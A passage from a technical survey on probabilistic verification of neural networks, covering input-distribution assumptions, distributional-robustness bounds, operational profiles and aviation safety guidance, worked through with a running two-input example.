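The zonotope method requires independent inputs. In a later talk, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, relax this requirement with copulas. A copula is a function C that combines the cumulative distribution functions of single inputs into their joint one:

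F(x1, x2) = C(F1(x1), F2(x2)).

For independent inputs, the copula C is the product of its arguments. The new method allows the distribution of each input to be uncertain but requires the exact copula. It uses the copula to assign a probability mass to each combination of intervals, then tracks each combination through the layers.

This version uses intervals instead of zonotopes, so its bounds loosen as networks get deeper. It also has to merge intervals at every ReLU. It matches zonotopes in only some of Goubault and colleagues' results, although they describe its performance as on par. With Gaussian inputs and 1,000 intervals each, it bounded one output probability of the toy network between 6.4% and 9.3%, compared with 6.6% to 6.7% for zonotopes.

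The method handles sigmoid units more naturally than ReLUs. Goubault and colleagues applied it to sigmoid networks trained to imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. The inputs are the positions of two trains and the speed of the moving one. The researchers calculated the probability that a network outputs advice to brake in several scenarios, including one where the rules always require braking and one where they never do. They modelled the inputs first with exact uniform distributions and then with Gaussians whose parameters were uncertain.

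### Only the mean and covariance

Sometimes an engineer can estimate the mean and covariance of the inputs but has no reason to assume a Gaussian or any other shape. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from an ellipsoid that must contain an input with probability at least p. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is the set where

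(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p).

The left-hand side is a squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Its average is n for every distribution with this mean and covariance, so it exceeds n/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. If the property holds throughout the ellipsoid, the violation probability is therefore at most 1 − p.

In the running example with mean (0, 0), standard deviations of 0.5 and no correlation, the largest safe ellipsoid is a disc with radius 1.06. To prove that it is safe, write y1 and y2 for the outputs of the two ReLUs. Every ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy. Using the last of these, one can rewrite the network as

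f = ⅔ [1.125 − x1² − x2² + (x1 − y1)² + (y1 − 0.75)² + (x2 − y2)² + (y2 − 0.75)²].

The last four terms are squares, so f cannot be negative on this disc, where x1² + x2² ≤ 1.125. The semidefinite method automates the search for such proofs. It adds up the conditions on the ReLUs with adjustable weights and looks for weights that prove the output safe. Finding these weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. The method can also look for the smallest ellipsoid that contains the network's outputs.

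The disc's squared radius is 4.5 times the variance of one input, so n/(1 − p) = 4.5 and the violation probability is at most 44%.

| What is known about the inputs | Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| mean and covariance | ellipsoid | 44% |
| mean and covariance | exact worst case | 24.6% |
| Gaussian | ellipsoid | 10.5% |
| Gaussian | direct calculation | 1.8% |

The exact worst-case distribution puts 75.4% of the probability at (−0.19, −0.19), 15.4% at (0.75, 0.75), and 4.6% at each of (1.5, −0.84) and (−0.84, 1.5). It has the required mean and covariance, and the last three points violate the property, for a total violation probability of 24.6%. Much of the increase from 1.8% to 44% is therefore unavoidable when the distribution's shape is unknown.

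The rest of the slack comes from the ellipsoid, which extends equally far in every direction, measured in standard deviations, even though violations may lie in only one direction. For a linear function of Gaussian inputs, the property holds with probability 95% if the violations begin 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. A proof using a 95% ellipsoid requires them to begin at least 3.3 standard deviations away with five inputs and 29 with 784. If only the mean and covariance are known, the distance for 784 inputs rises to 125. The weighted conditions on the ReLUs add no slack in this linear example, but they usually do in larger networks.

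Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method only on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 units. The inputs were Gaussian, so the experiments didn't cover the case where only the mean and covariance are known.

The semidefinite method did badly in later tests by Wang and Tsiotras. The property held with the required probability for 49 of their 60 tiny networks, but the method proved none of these cases, even without a time limit. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks it ran out of memory every time, and on ACAS Xu it always reached the 120-second limit. The method performs poorly partly because it has a weight for every pair of units in a layer, or over 500,000 weights for a layer of 1,024 units.

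### A maximum distance from a reference distribution

An engineer may instead have a reference distribution, perhaps learned from data, and a limit on how far the true one can be from it. Let p and q be the densities of the reference distribution P and the true distribution Q. For any violation set V,

Q(V) − P(V) = ∫_V (q − p) dx ≤ ∫_{q>p} (q − p) dx = ½ ∫ |q − p| dx.

The inequality holds because the integral is largest over the set of inputs where q exceeds p. The last step holds because both densities integrate to one, so the total amount by which q exceeds p equals the total amount by which it falls short elsewhere. The final expression is the total variation distance between the distributions. Exchanging p and q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the probabilities of any violation under the two distributions differ by at most this distance.

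The bound can be nearly exact. In the earlier example where a generator missed 2% of the real inputs, the total variation distance was 0.02 and the computed violation probability was 6.8%. The bound was 8.8%, and the true probability was 8.7%.

It can also be very loose. Suppose the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) shifts by 0.1 in each coordinate. The length of this shift is 0.141, and the total variation distance is

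2Φ(0.141/(2 × 0.5)) − 1 = 0.112.

The violation probability could therefore rise from 1.8% to about 13%, but a direct calculation gives only 3.5%. The bound is loose because the new density is higher on the whole half-plane x1 + x2 > 0.1, and near the mean most of that half-plane is safe. But if nothing else is known about the true distribution, 13% is the best possible bound, because the change in distribution could move 11.2% of the probability from safe inputs to violating ones.

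Knowing more about the change gives a tighter bound. If the true distribution is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate and a mean shifted by a distance d, then

Q(V) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(V)) + d/σ).

The certified distance in randomized smoothing comes from the same inequality. Here the inequality gives 3.5%, almost exactly the true value, because most of the violations lie beyond a line perpendicular to the shift. Alternatively, if the density q is never more than c times the density p, the violation probability can grow by at most a factor of c. For this shift, the ratio reaches its maximum of 4.8 at the corner (2, 2), so the bound is 8.5%.

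| Limit on the change, wide enough to allow this shift | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with its mean shifted by at most 0.141 | 3.5% |
| density at most 4.8 times the reference density | 8.5% |
| total variation distance at most 0.112 | 13% |
| Wasserstein distance at most 0.141 | 30% |

Limits on the density ratio are especially useful for rare violations. A total variation distance of 0.001 is enough to allow the 10,000-fold rise from 10⁻⁷ in the earlier generator example, whereas a density ratio of at most 4.8 keeps the violation probability at or below 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

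The total variation distance also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If all 784 pixels of an image shift by 0.2 standard deviations, as each input does in the example, the distance is 0.995, so the bound barely restricts the violation probability.

Bounds from samples transfer in the same way. If sampling shows that at most 0.1% of inputs from the reference distribution violate the property, the violation probability under the true distribution is at most 0.1% plus the total variation distance, with the same statistical confidence. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* proposes a statistical method for black-box systems that directly provides guarantees over a large family of distributions. It combines an ensemble technique with imprecise probabilities, the theory that includes p-boxes and Dempster–Shafer structures.

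Total variation distance doesn't account for how similar two inputs are. If sensor noise moves almost every real image off the surface that contains the generated ones, the total variation distance between real and generated images is 1, however realistic the generated images look.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a slightly inaccurate image counts as a small error. Given a limit on this distance, the worst case moves probability into the violation set from the nearest safe inputs until it reaches the limit. In the running example, a limit of 0.141 allows another 28% of the probability to move into the violation set, over an average distance of 0.5, which gives the 30% in the table.

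The bound is so high because it covers the case where exactly the most harmful inputs move, which doesn't happen in an ordinary shift of the mean. It also depends on the distance between the safe inputs and the violations. A controller that works with a wide margin on almost every generated image can tolerate some inaccuracy in the generator, even if no real image exactly matches a generated one.

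## What can justify the choice of distribution

An engineer who uses a violation probability to show that a system is safe needs two premises:

1. The violation probability is small under the stated distribution.
2. The inputs that the system receives in use follow that distribution.

If both premises are true, violations in use will be rare. Every method described so far proves or estimates only the first premise. The second is a claim about sensors, weather, customers or air traffic, so it needs evidence from outside the network. An ambiguity set weakens the second premise to the claim that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, but that claim also needs evidence.

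Doubt about the input distribution can matter far more than the certified violation probability. Suppose an engineer proves a violation probability of 10⁻⁹, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the distribution is wrong and the true value is 10⁻⁴. The engineer's overall probability that the next input violates the property is then about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the certified value. A tighter proof would barely reduce it.

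### Ignorance and the uniform distribution

People often justify the uniform distribution by appealing to ignorance. If an engineer knows of no reason why one input should be more common than another, it seems fair to treat all inputs as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference.

If one chooses a uniform distribution out of ignorance, the violation probability depends on how one measures the input. Let v be a vehicle's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and suppose the property fails when v is above 0.5. If v is uniform on [0, 1], the violation probability is 50%. But an engineer could also describe the vehicle by its kinetic energy, which is proportional to v². If v² is uniform on [0, 1], the property fails when v² is above 0.25, and the violation probability is 75%. Someone who knows nothing about the speed also knows nothing about the energy, so they have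 no reason to prefer one distribution over the other.

The same problem arises beyond squares. If a continuous variable v has the cumulative distribution function F, then F(v) is uniform. Abu Zaid and colleagues cite a theorem that extends this to many variables: a smooth invertible map can turn any distribution with a density into any other. Every such distribution is therefore uniform in some coordinates, so calling a distribution uniform does little to justify it without a reason for choosing those coordinates.

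The size of the box matters too. The table applies the formula of the running example to boxes of different sizes.

| Box for each input | Uniform fraction of violations |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3.1% |
| −2 to 2 | 30.5% |
| −4 to 4 | 54.5% |

For a worst-case proof, a larger box is the cautious choice, because a property that holds on it also holds on every box inside it. For the fraction of uniformly distributed inputs that violate the property, neither a larger nor a smaller box is always the cautious choice. If violations are concentrated near the centre, a larger box lowers the fraction and makes the network look better.

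The Gaussians in the ProbStar benchmarks, which Goubault and Putot reuse, are also a convention. Each side of the box is three standard deviations from the centre. In the running example, this rule gives a standard deviation of 0.67 and a violation probability of 6.3%. It lets researchers compare tools on the same problem, but it is not based on how aircraft encounter each other.

The uniform distribution can still be a reasonable choice. It is easy to reproduce, and an engineer cannot adjust its shape to get a better result. It sometimes has a physical justification too. When a digital sensor rounds a signal that varies over many steps, the rounding error is approximately uniform within one step. Any smooth density is also nearly constant over a very small region, so the uniform distribution is a good approximation there. These last two justifications rely on knowledge of the inputs rather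 than ignorance of them.

### Gaussian noise and the quality of the fit

The usual argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem. A sum of many small independent disturbances is approximately Gaussian, and sensor noise often has many small causes. This is good evidence for the general shape of the noise, but it doesn't determine the standard deviation. The approximation is also worst in the tails, where violations often occur.

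The table shows how the violation probability in the running example depends on the details of the distribution. The mean is always (0, 0), and there is no truncation.

| Assumed distribution of the two inputs | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| independent Gaussians, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.8% |
| independent Gaussians, standard deviation 0.6 | 4.3% |
| Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5 and correlation 0.5 | 4.2% |
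| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, both inputs always equal | 6.7% |
| independent Laplace variables, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.6% |

If an engineer estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 from 50 independent measurements, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.42 to 0.62. The violation probability could then be from 0.6% to 5.0%, even if the noise is exactly Gaussian. With 5,000 measurements, that range narrows to 1.6% to 2.0%.

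The probability of a rare violation is much more sensitive to the standard deviation. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.12 raises the earlier bound on the violation probability from 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of over 6,000. Computing the probability to many decimal places is therefore of little use if the standard deviation is uncertain by 20%.

The shape of the tail has a similar effect. A Gaussian variable is more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in a billion draws. A Laplace variable with the same standard deviation is that far above its mean about once in 10,000 draws.

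A large sample would distinguish these two distributions by their shape near the mean. Occasional faults are harder to notice. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, except that one reading in 10,000 comes from a loose cable and always violates the property. An engineer who takes 1,000 measurements has about a 90% chance of seeing no fault, and the Gaussian would then fit the data well. But the violation probability is at least 10⁻⁴, whatever the Gaussian calculation gives.

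The assumption of independence also needs justification. Two sensors' errors may be correlated because the sensors share a power supply or heat up together. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 increases the probability of violation about as much as raising the standard deviation to 0.6.

Errors can also be correlated over time. Suppose a system can tolerate one or two violations but not three in a row. If successive inputs are independent, the probability that three given inputs all violate the property is 0.018³, or about one in 170,000. If the noise stays the same for all three inputs, for example because of dirt on a lens, the probability is about one in 56. The violation probability for a single input is 0.018 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

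### Operational profiles

Recorded data provide more direct evidence about the inputs. Software engineers have long used an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs when a system is in use. If customers use one function a thousand times as often as another, a fault in the first reduces reliability more than an equally bad fault in the second.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, apply this idea to neural networks and credit the term to John Musa's work on software in 1993. They define reliability as the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. This is the violation probability, with correct classification as the property and the operational profile as the input distribution. They divide the inputs into m small cells and write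 it as

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_mλ_m,

where w_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λ_i is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

They estimate the weights with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each recorded input and averages the bumps. They estimate each λ_i by running the network on random inputs from the cell, or by using the multilevel splitting method of Webb and colleagues when errors are rare. They choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. A cell that contains recorded inputs takes their label, but if the labels disagree, the method counts the whole cell as misclassified. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself gives most often.

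| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells, equal weights | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.8% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, weighting by the profile lowers the estimate by almost two thirds because the errors are concentrated in cells with few images. On CIFAR-10, the weights make almost no difference. Neither dataset records the inputs of a real system, so these figures aren't estimates of reliability in any particular use.

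The results for points in a square are suspiciously low. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data follow the operational profile. If so, the error on test data directly estimates the same probability, but that error is almost ten times the weighted average for the sparse data. The rule for empty cells may explain this. If the network misclassifies an entire empty cell, the method takes the wrong label from the network's own vote and records no errors there.

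The published confidence bounds also look wrong. For the main example, the estimate is 0.4891%, the listed variance is 0.000004, and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, which would give about 0.88%. The published bound instead matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. (It would be right if the column labelled as variance actually lists standard deviations.)

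The method also assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell. This is harmless when the cells are very small, but coarse cells can distort the result. With the nine boxes from the branch-and-bound example as cells, the weights are correct, but the uniform assumption gives a violation probability of 7.2% instead of 1.8%, because most of the Gaussian's probability within each undecided box is on the safe side.

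In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method to images from underwater and ground robots. There are too many cells to examine them all, so they pick recorded images at random, estimate the error rate in a small box around each, and average the results with weights proportional to the estimated density. This would be right if the recorded images were spread evenly over the input space. But if the images already follow the operational profile, as the paper assumes, a simple average would be correct, and weighting by density counts the profile twice because common images already appear more often in the sample. In the running example, this double counting would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35 and the violation probability from 1.8% to 0.14%.

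### Balanced data and missing conditions

Both papers acknowledge that training data often don't follow the operational profile. Developers usually collect a balanced dataset, with similar numbers of examples from every category, so that the network learns all of them.

Suppose a network misclassifies 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time images. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 1.05%. If 5% of the images in use are taken at night, the error rate is about 0.2%, and for a vehicle that works mostly at night it could be close to 2%. An engineer with good information about how often each condition occurs can correct for this by weighting the conditions accordingly. Dong and colleagues point out that this information can be collected without labels. It can come from earlier products, simulations or expert judgement, although expert judgement is hard to check.

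Reweighting recorded inputs cannot correct for a condition that is missing from them. If 10,000 independent recorded inputs include no heavy snow, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of inputs with heavy snow in use is still about 0.03%. The recordings therefore cannot support a claim that the violation probability is below 0.03% unless there is other evidence that the network works in heavy snow or that heavy snow will not occur.

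Conditions that nobody has thought of may also be missing. The Good–Turing estimate of their total probability is roughly the number of conditions recorded exactly once, divided by the number of recorded inputs. If 12 conditions each appear once in 10,000 recorded inputs, unseen conditions make up about 0.12% of inputs.

A fitted density can hide these gaps, because kernel density estimation gives a value even where there are no data. This value depends on the shape and width of the bumps placed at the data points. The width also distorts the estimate where there are plenty of data. In the running example, Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of 0.2 would increase the fitted standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.54 and the violation probability from 1.8% to 2.7%, even with unlimited data.

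### Changes in use

An operational profile describes past inputs, and future inputs can differ because sensors wear out, a company enters a new market, or an airport changes its approach routes. In the running example, even the small shift considered earlier, 0.1 in each mean, nearly doubles the violation probability, to 3.5%.

Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile while the system is in use and running a detector for sudden changes. This works well for changes that affect most inputs. A test designed for the shift of 0.1 needs about 135 independent inputs to detect it 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Changes in how often rare inputs occur take much longer to notice. If a sensor fault goes from one in a million inputs to one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

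A controller can also change its own inputs, because its actions affect the state of the vehicle, which determines what the sensors measure next. Recordings of a careful human pilot might show an aircraft close to the centreline almost all the time. A network that steers less precisely will receive images from further from it, where it may perform worse and drift further.

Suppose the two inputs of the running example are deviations from a planned course, and a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.43 is added to each at every step. If the controller removes half of each deviation at every step, the standard deviation of each input settles at 0.43/√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.5. A new controller that removes only a fifth would leave it at 0.43/√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.72. The violation probability would then be 8.5%, but an estimate from recordings made with the old controller would still be 1.8%.

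The engineer therefore needs recordings or simulations with the new controller. Alternatively, the engineer can specify a distribution for only the starting state and the disturbances, then compute later inputs from the controller and the equations of motion. The ProbStar analysis of cruise control does something similar, starting from a distribution over initial states. This approach requires fewer assumptions, but the distribution of disturbances still needs to be justified and the equations must be accurate.

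### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker makes the second premise false by choosing inputs for their effect on the network. An attacker who can submit any input to the running example can submit (2, 2) every time. The violation probability of 1.8% is then unrelated to how often violations occur, as a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would be.

Even a few attacks can account for most of the violation probability. If one input in a thousand comes from an attacker who always succeeds, the probability is at least 0.1%, however rarely the other inputs violate the property.

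Many hazards, such as fog and worn sensors, do not target a network's weak points as an adversary would. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests which ignore the operational profile can waste effort on misclassified inputs that rarely or never occur in use. It proposes looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur.

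This reply is convincing for an aircraft camera that nobody can easily tamper with, but it fails for a spam filter, since many of the filter's inputs come from people trying to get past it. The second premise therefore includes the assumption that there are no attackers, which needs support from facts about who can influence the inputs and what they could gain.

Sometimes inputs are partly random and partly chosen by an attacker. Suppose each input comes from the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), and an attacker can then change each coordinate by up to 0.1. Larger inputs never undo a violation in the running example, so the attacker's best choice is always to add 0.1 to both coordinates. This has the same effect as the shift in the means, so violations occur 3.5% of the time. For other networks, one can calculate the probability of drawing an input with a violation nearby. This combines a distribution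 over natural inputs with a worst-case guarantee against small changes.

### Safety guidance on representative data

Safety engineers usually start with an operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) proposes a way to define this domain for aircraft through parameters and categories of data that a system may encounter. Like the region R in a verification problem, such a domain defines which inputs are allowed, using ranges such as "visibility above 5 kilometres". A violation probability also requires information about how often each input occurs.

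The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in March 2024. The paper requires applicants to specify the parameters of the domain and have experts review their ranges and how they depend on each other. Applicants must also set requirements for the completeness and representativeness of the data, and for the level of confidence that the data still apply during the period of intended use.

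Data are complete if they cover the whole domain. One suggested check is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Data are representative if they were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The word "uniformly" is misleading, because the right distribution need not be uniform.

These two requirements can conflict. The guidance suggests improving completeness by thinning out dense clusters and adding examples where there are gaps. This helps a network learn rare conditions, but the dataset then no longer follows the true distribution, unless that distribution happens to be even. An engineer who wants to estimate a violation probability should therefore keep a separate sample that follows actual use, or record weights that restore the original frequencies.

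For simple parameters such as altitude or brightness, EASA lists standard statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Passing such a test can be weak evidence. With 200 measurements, it rejects the stated distribution at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 0.096. For Gaussians with standard deviations 0.5 and 0.6, the gap is at most 0.044, so the test would usually accept 0.5 when the truth is 0.6. The violation probability in the running example would then be 2.4 times higher than stated. A test of the variance on the same 200 measurements would detect the error about 95% of the time if the noise is Gaussian. The best test is one that is sensitive to the errors that most affect the violation probability.

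EASA acknowledges that checks on simple parameters may be too shallow for images, and that reliable information about the distributions within the domain is hard to get. It expects that assessing completeness will usually require extensive expert judgement. It also tells applicants to set the requirements for their tests before choosing and applying the tests, to avoid justifying the data after the fact. This is sensible, because an engineer could otherwise try several distributions and report the one with the lowest violation probability.

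In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Its slides on the proposal include an examination for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This clearly applies to controllers whose outputs affect their later inputs.

For road vehicles, the main recent document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), which covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced vehicles. In its summary of the draft, ISO lists data quality and completeness among the subjects, along with the evidence needed to argue that the whole system is safe.

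### What a certificate should state

A violation probability is easier to assess if whoever reports it also gives the reasons for choosing the input distribution. Dong and colleagues place their reliability estimates in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. They also derive the network's permitted error rate from a limit on accidents for the whole vehicle. An assurance case of this kind should include, as a claim with its own evidence, that the input distribution is appropriate.

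The table shows what a certificate for the running example might contain if an engineer had estimated the standard deviation from 50 measurements and the permitted violation probability were 5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property and region | f > 0 for all real inputs |
| Distribution | independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 |
| Source | 50 independent measurements of sensor noise, with the date, place and equipment |
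| Evidence of fit | tests of the variance, tails and correlation, chosen before the analysis |
| Result | violation probability of 1.8%, computed by numerical integration |
| Sensitivity to the standard deviation | 0.6% to 5.0% over its 95% confidence interval |
| Sensitivity to other assumptions | 3.5% if both means rise by 0.1, and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.5 |
| Not covered | sensor faults, deliberate attacks, changes of equipment |
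| Renewal | after a change of sensor or controller, or an alarm from the monitoring system |

If the result comes from sampling, the certificate should also include the number of samples, the statistical confidence, and a note that this confidence does not apply to the choice of distribution.

It also helps to report how far the distribution can change before the verdict changes. Here the violation probability reaches the 5% limit at a standard deviation of about 0.62, the upper end of the confidence interval. Each of the other two changes alone leaves the probability below the limit, but a higher standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 together could push it above. Fifty measurements are therefore barely enough to support the verdict, and collecting more would be worthwhile before computing the 1.8% more precisely.
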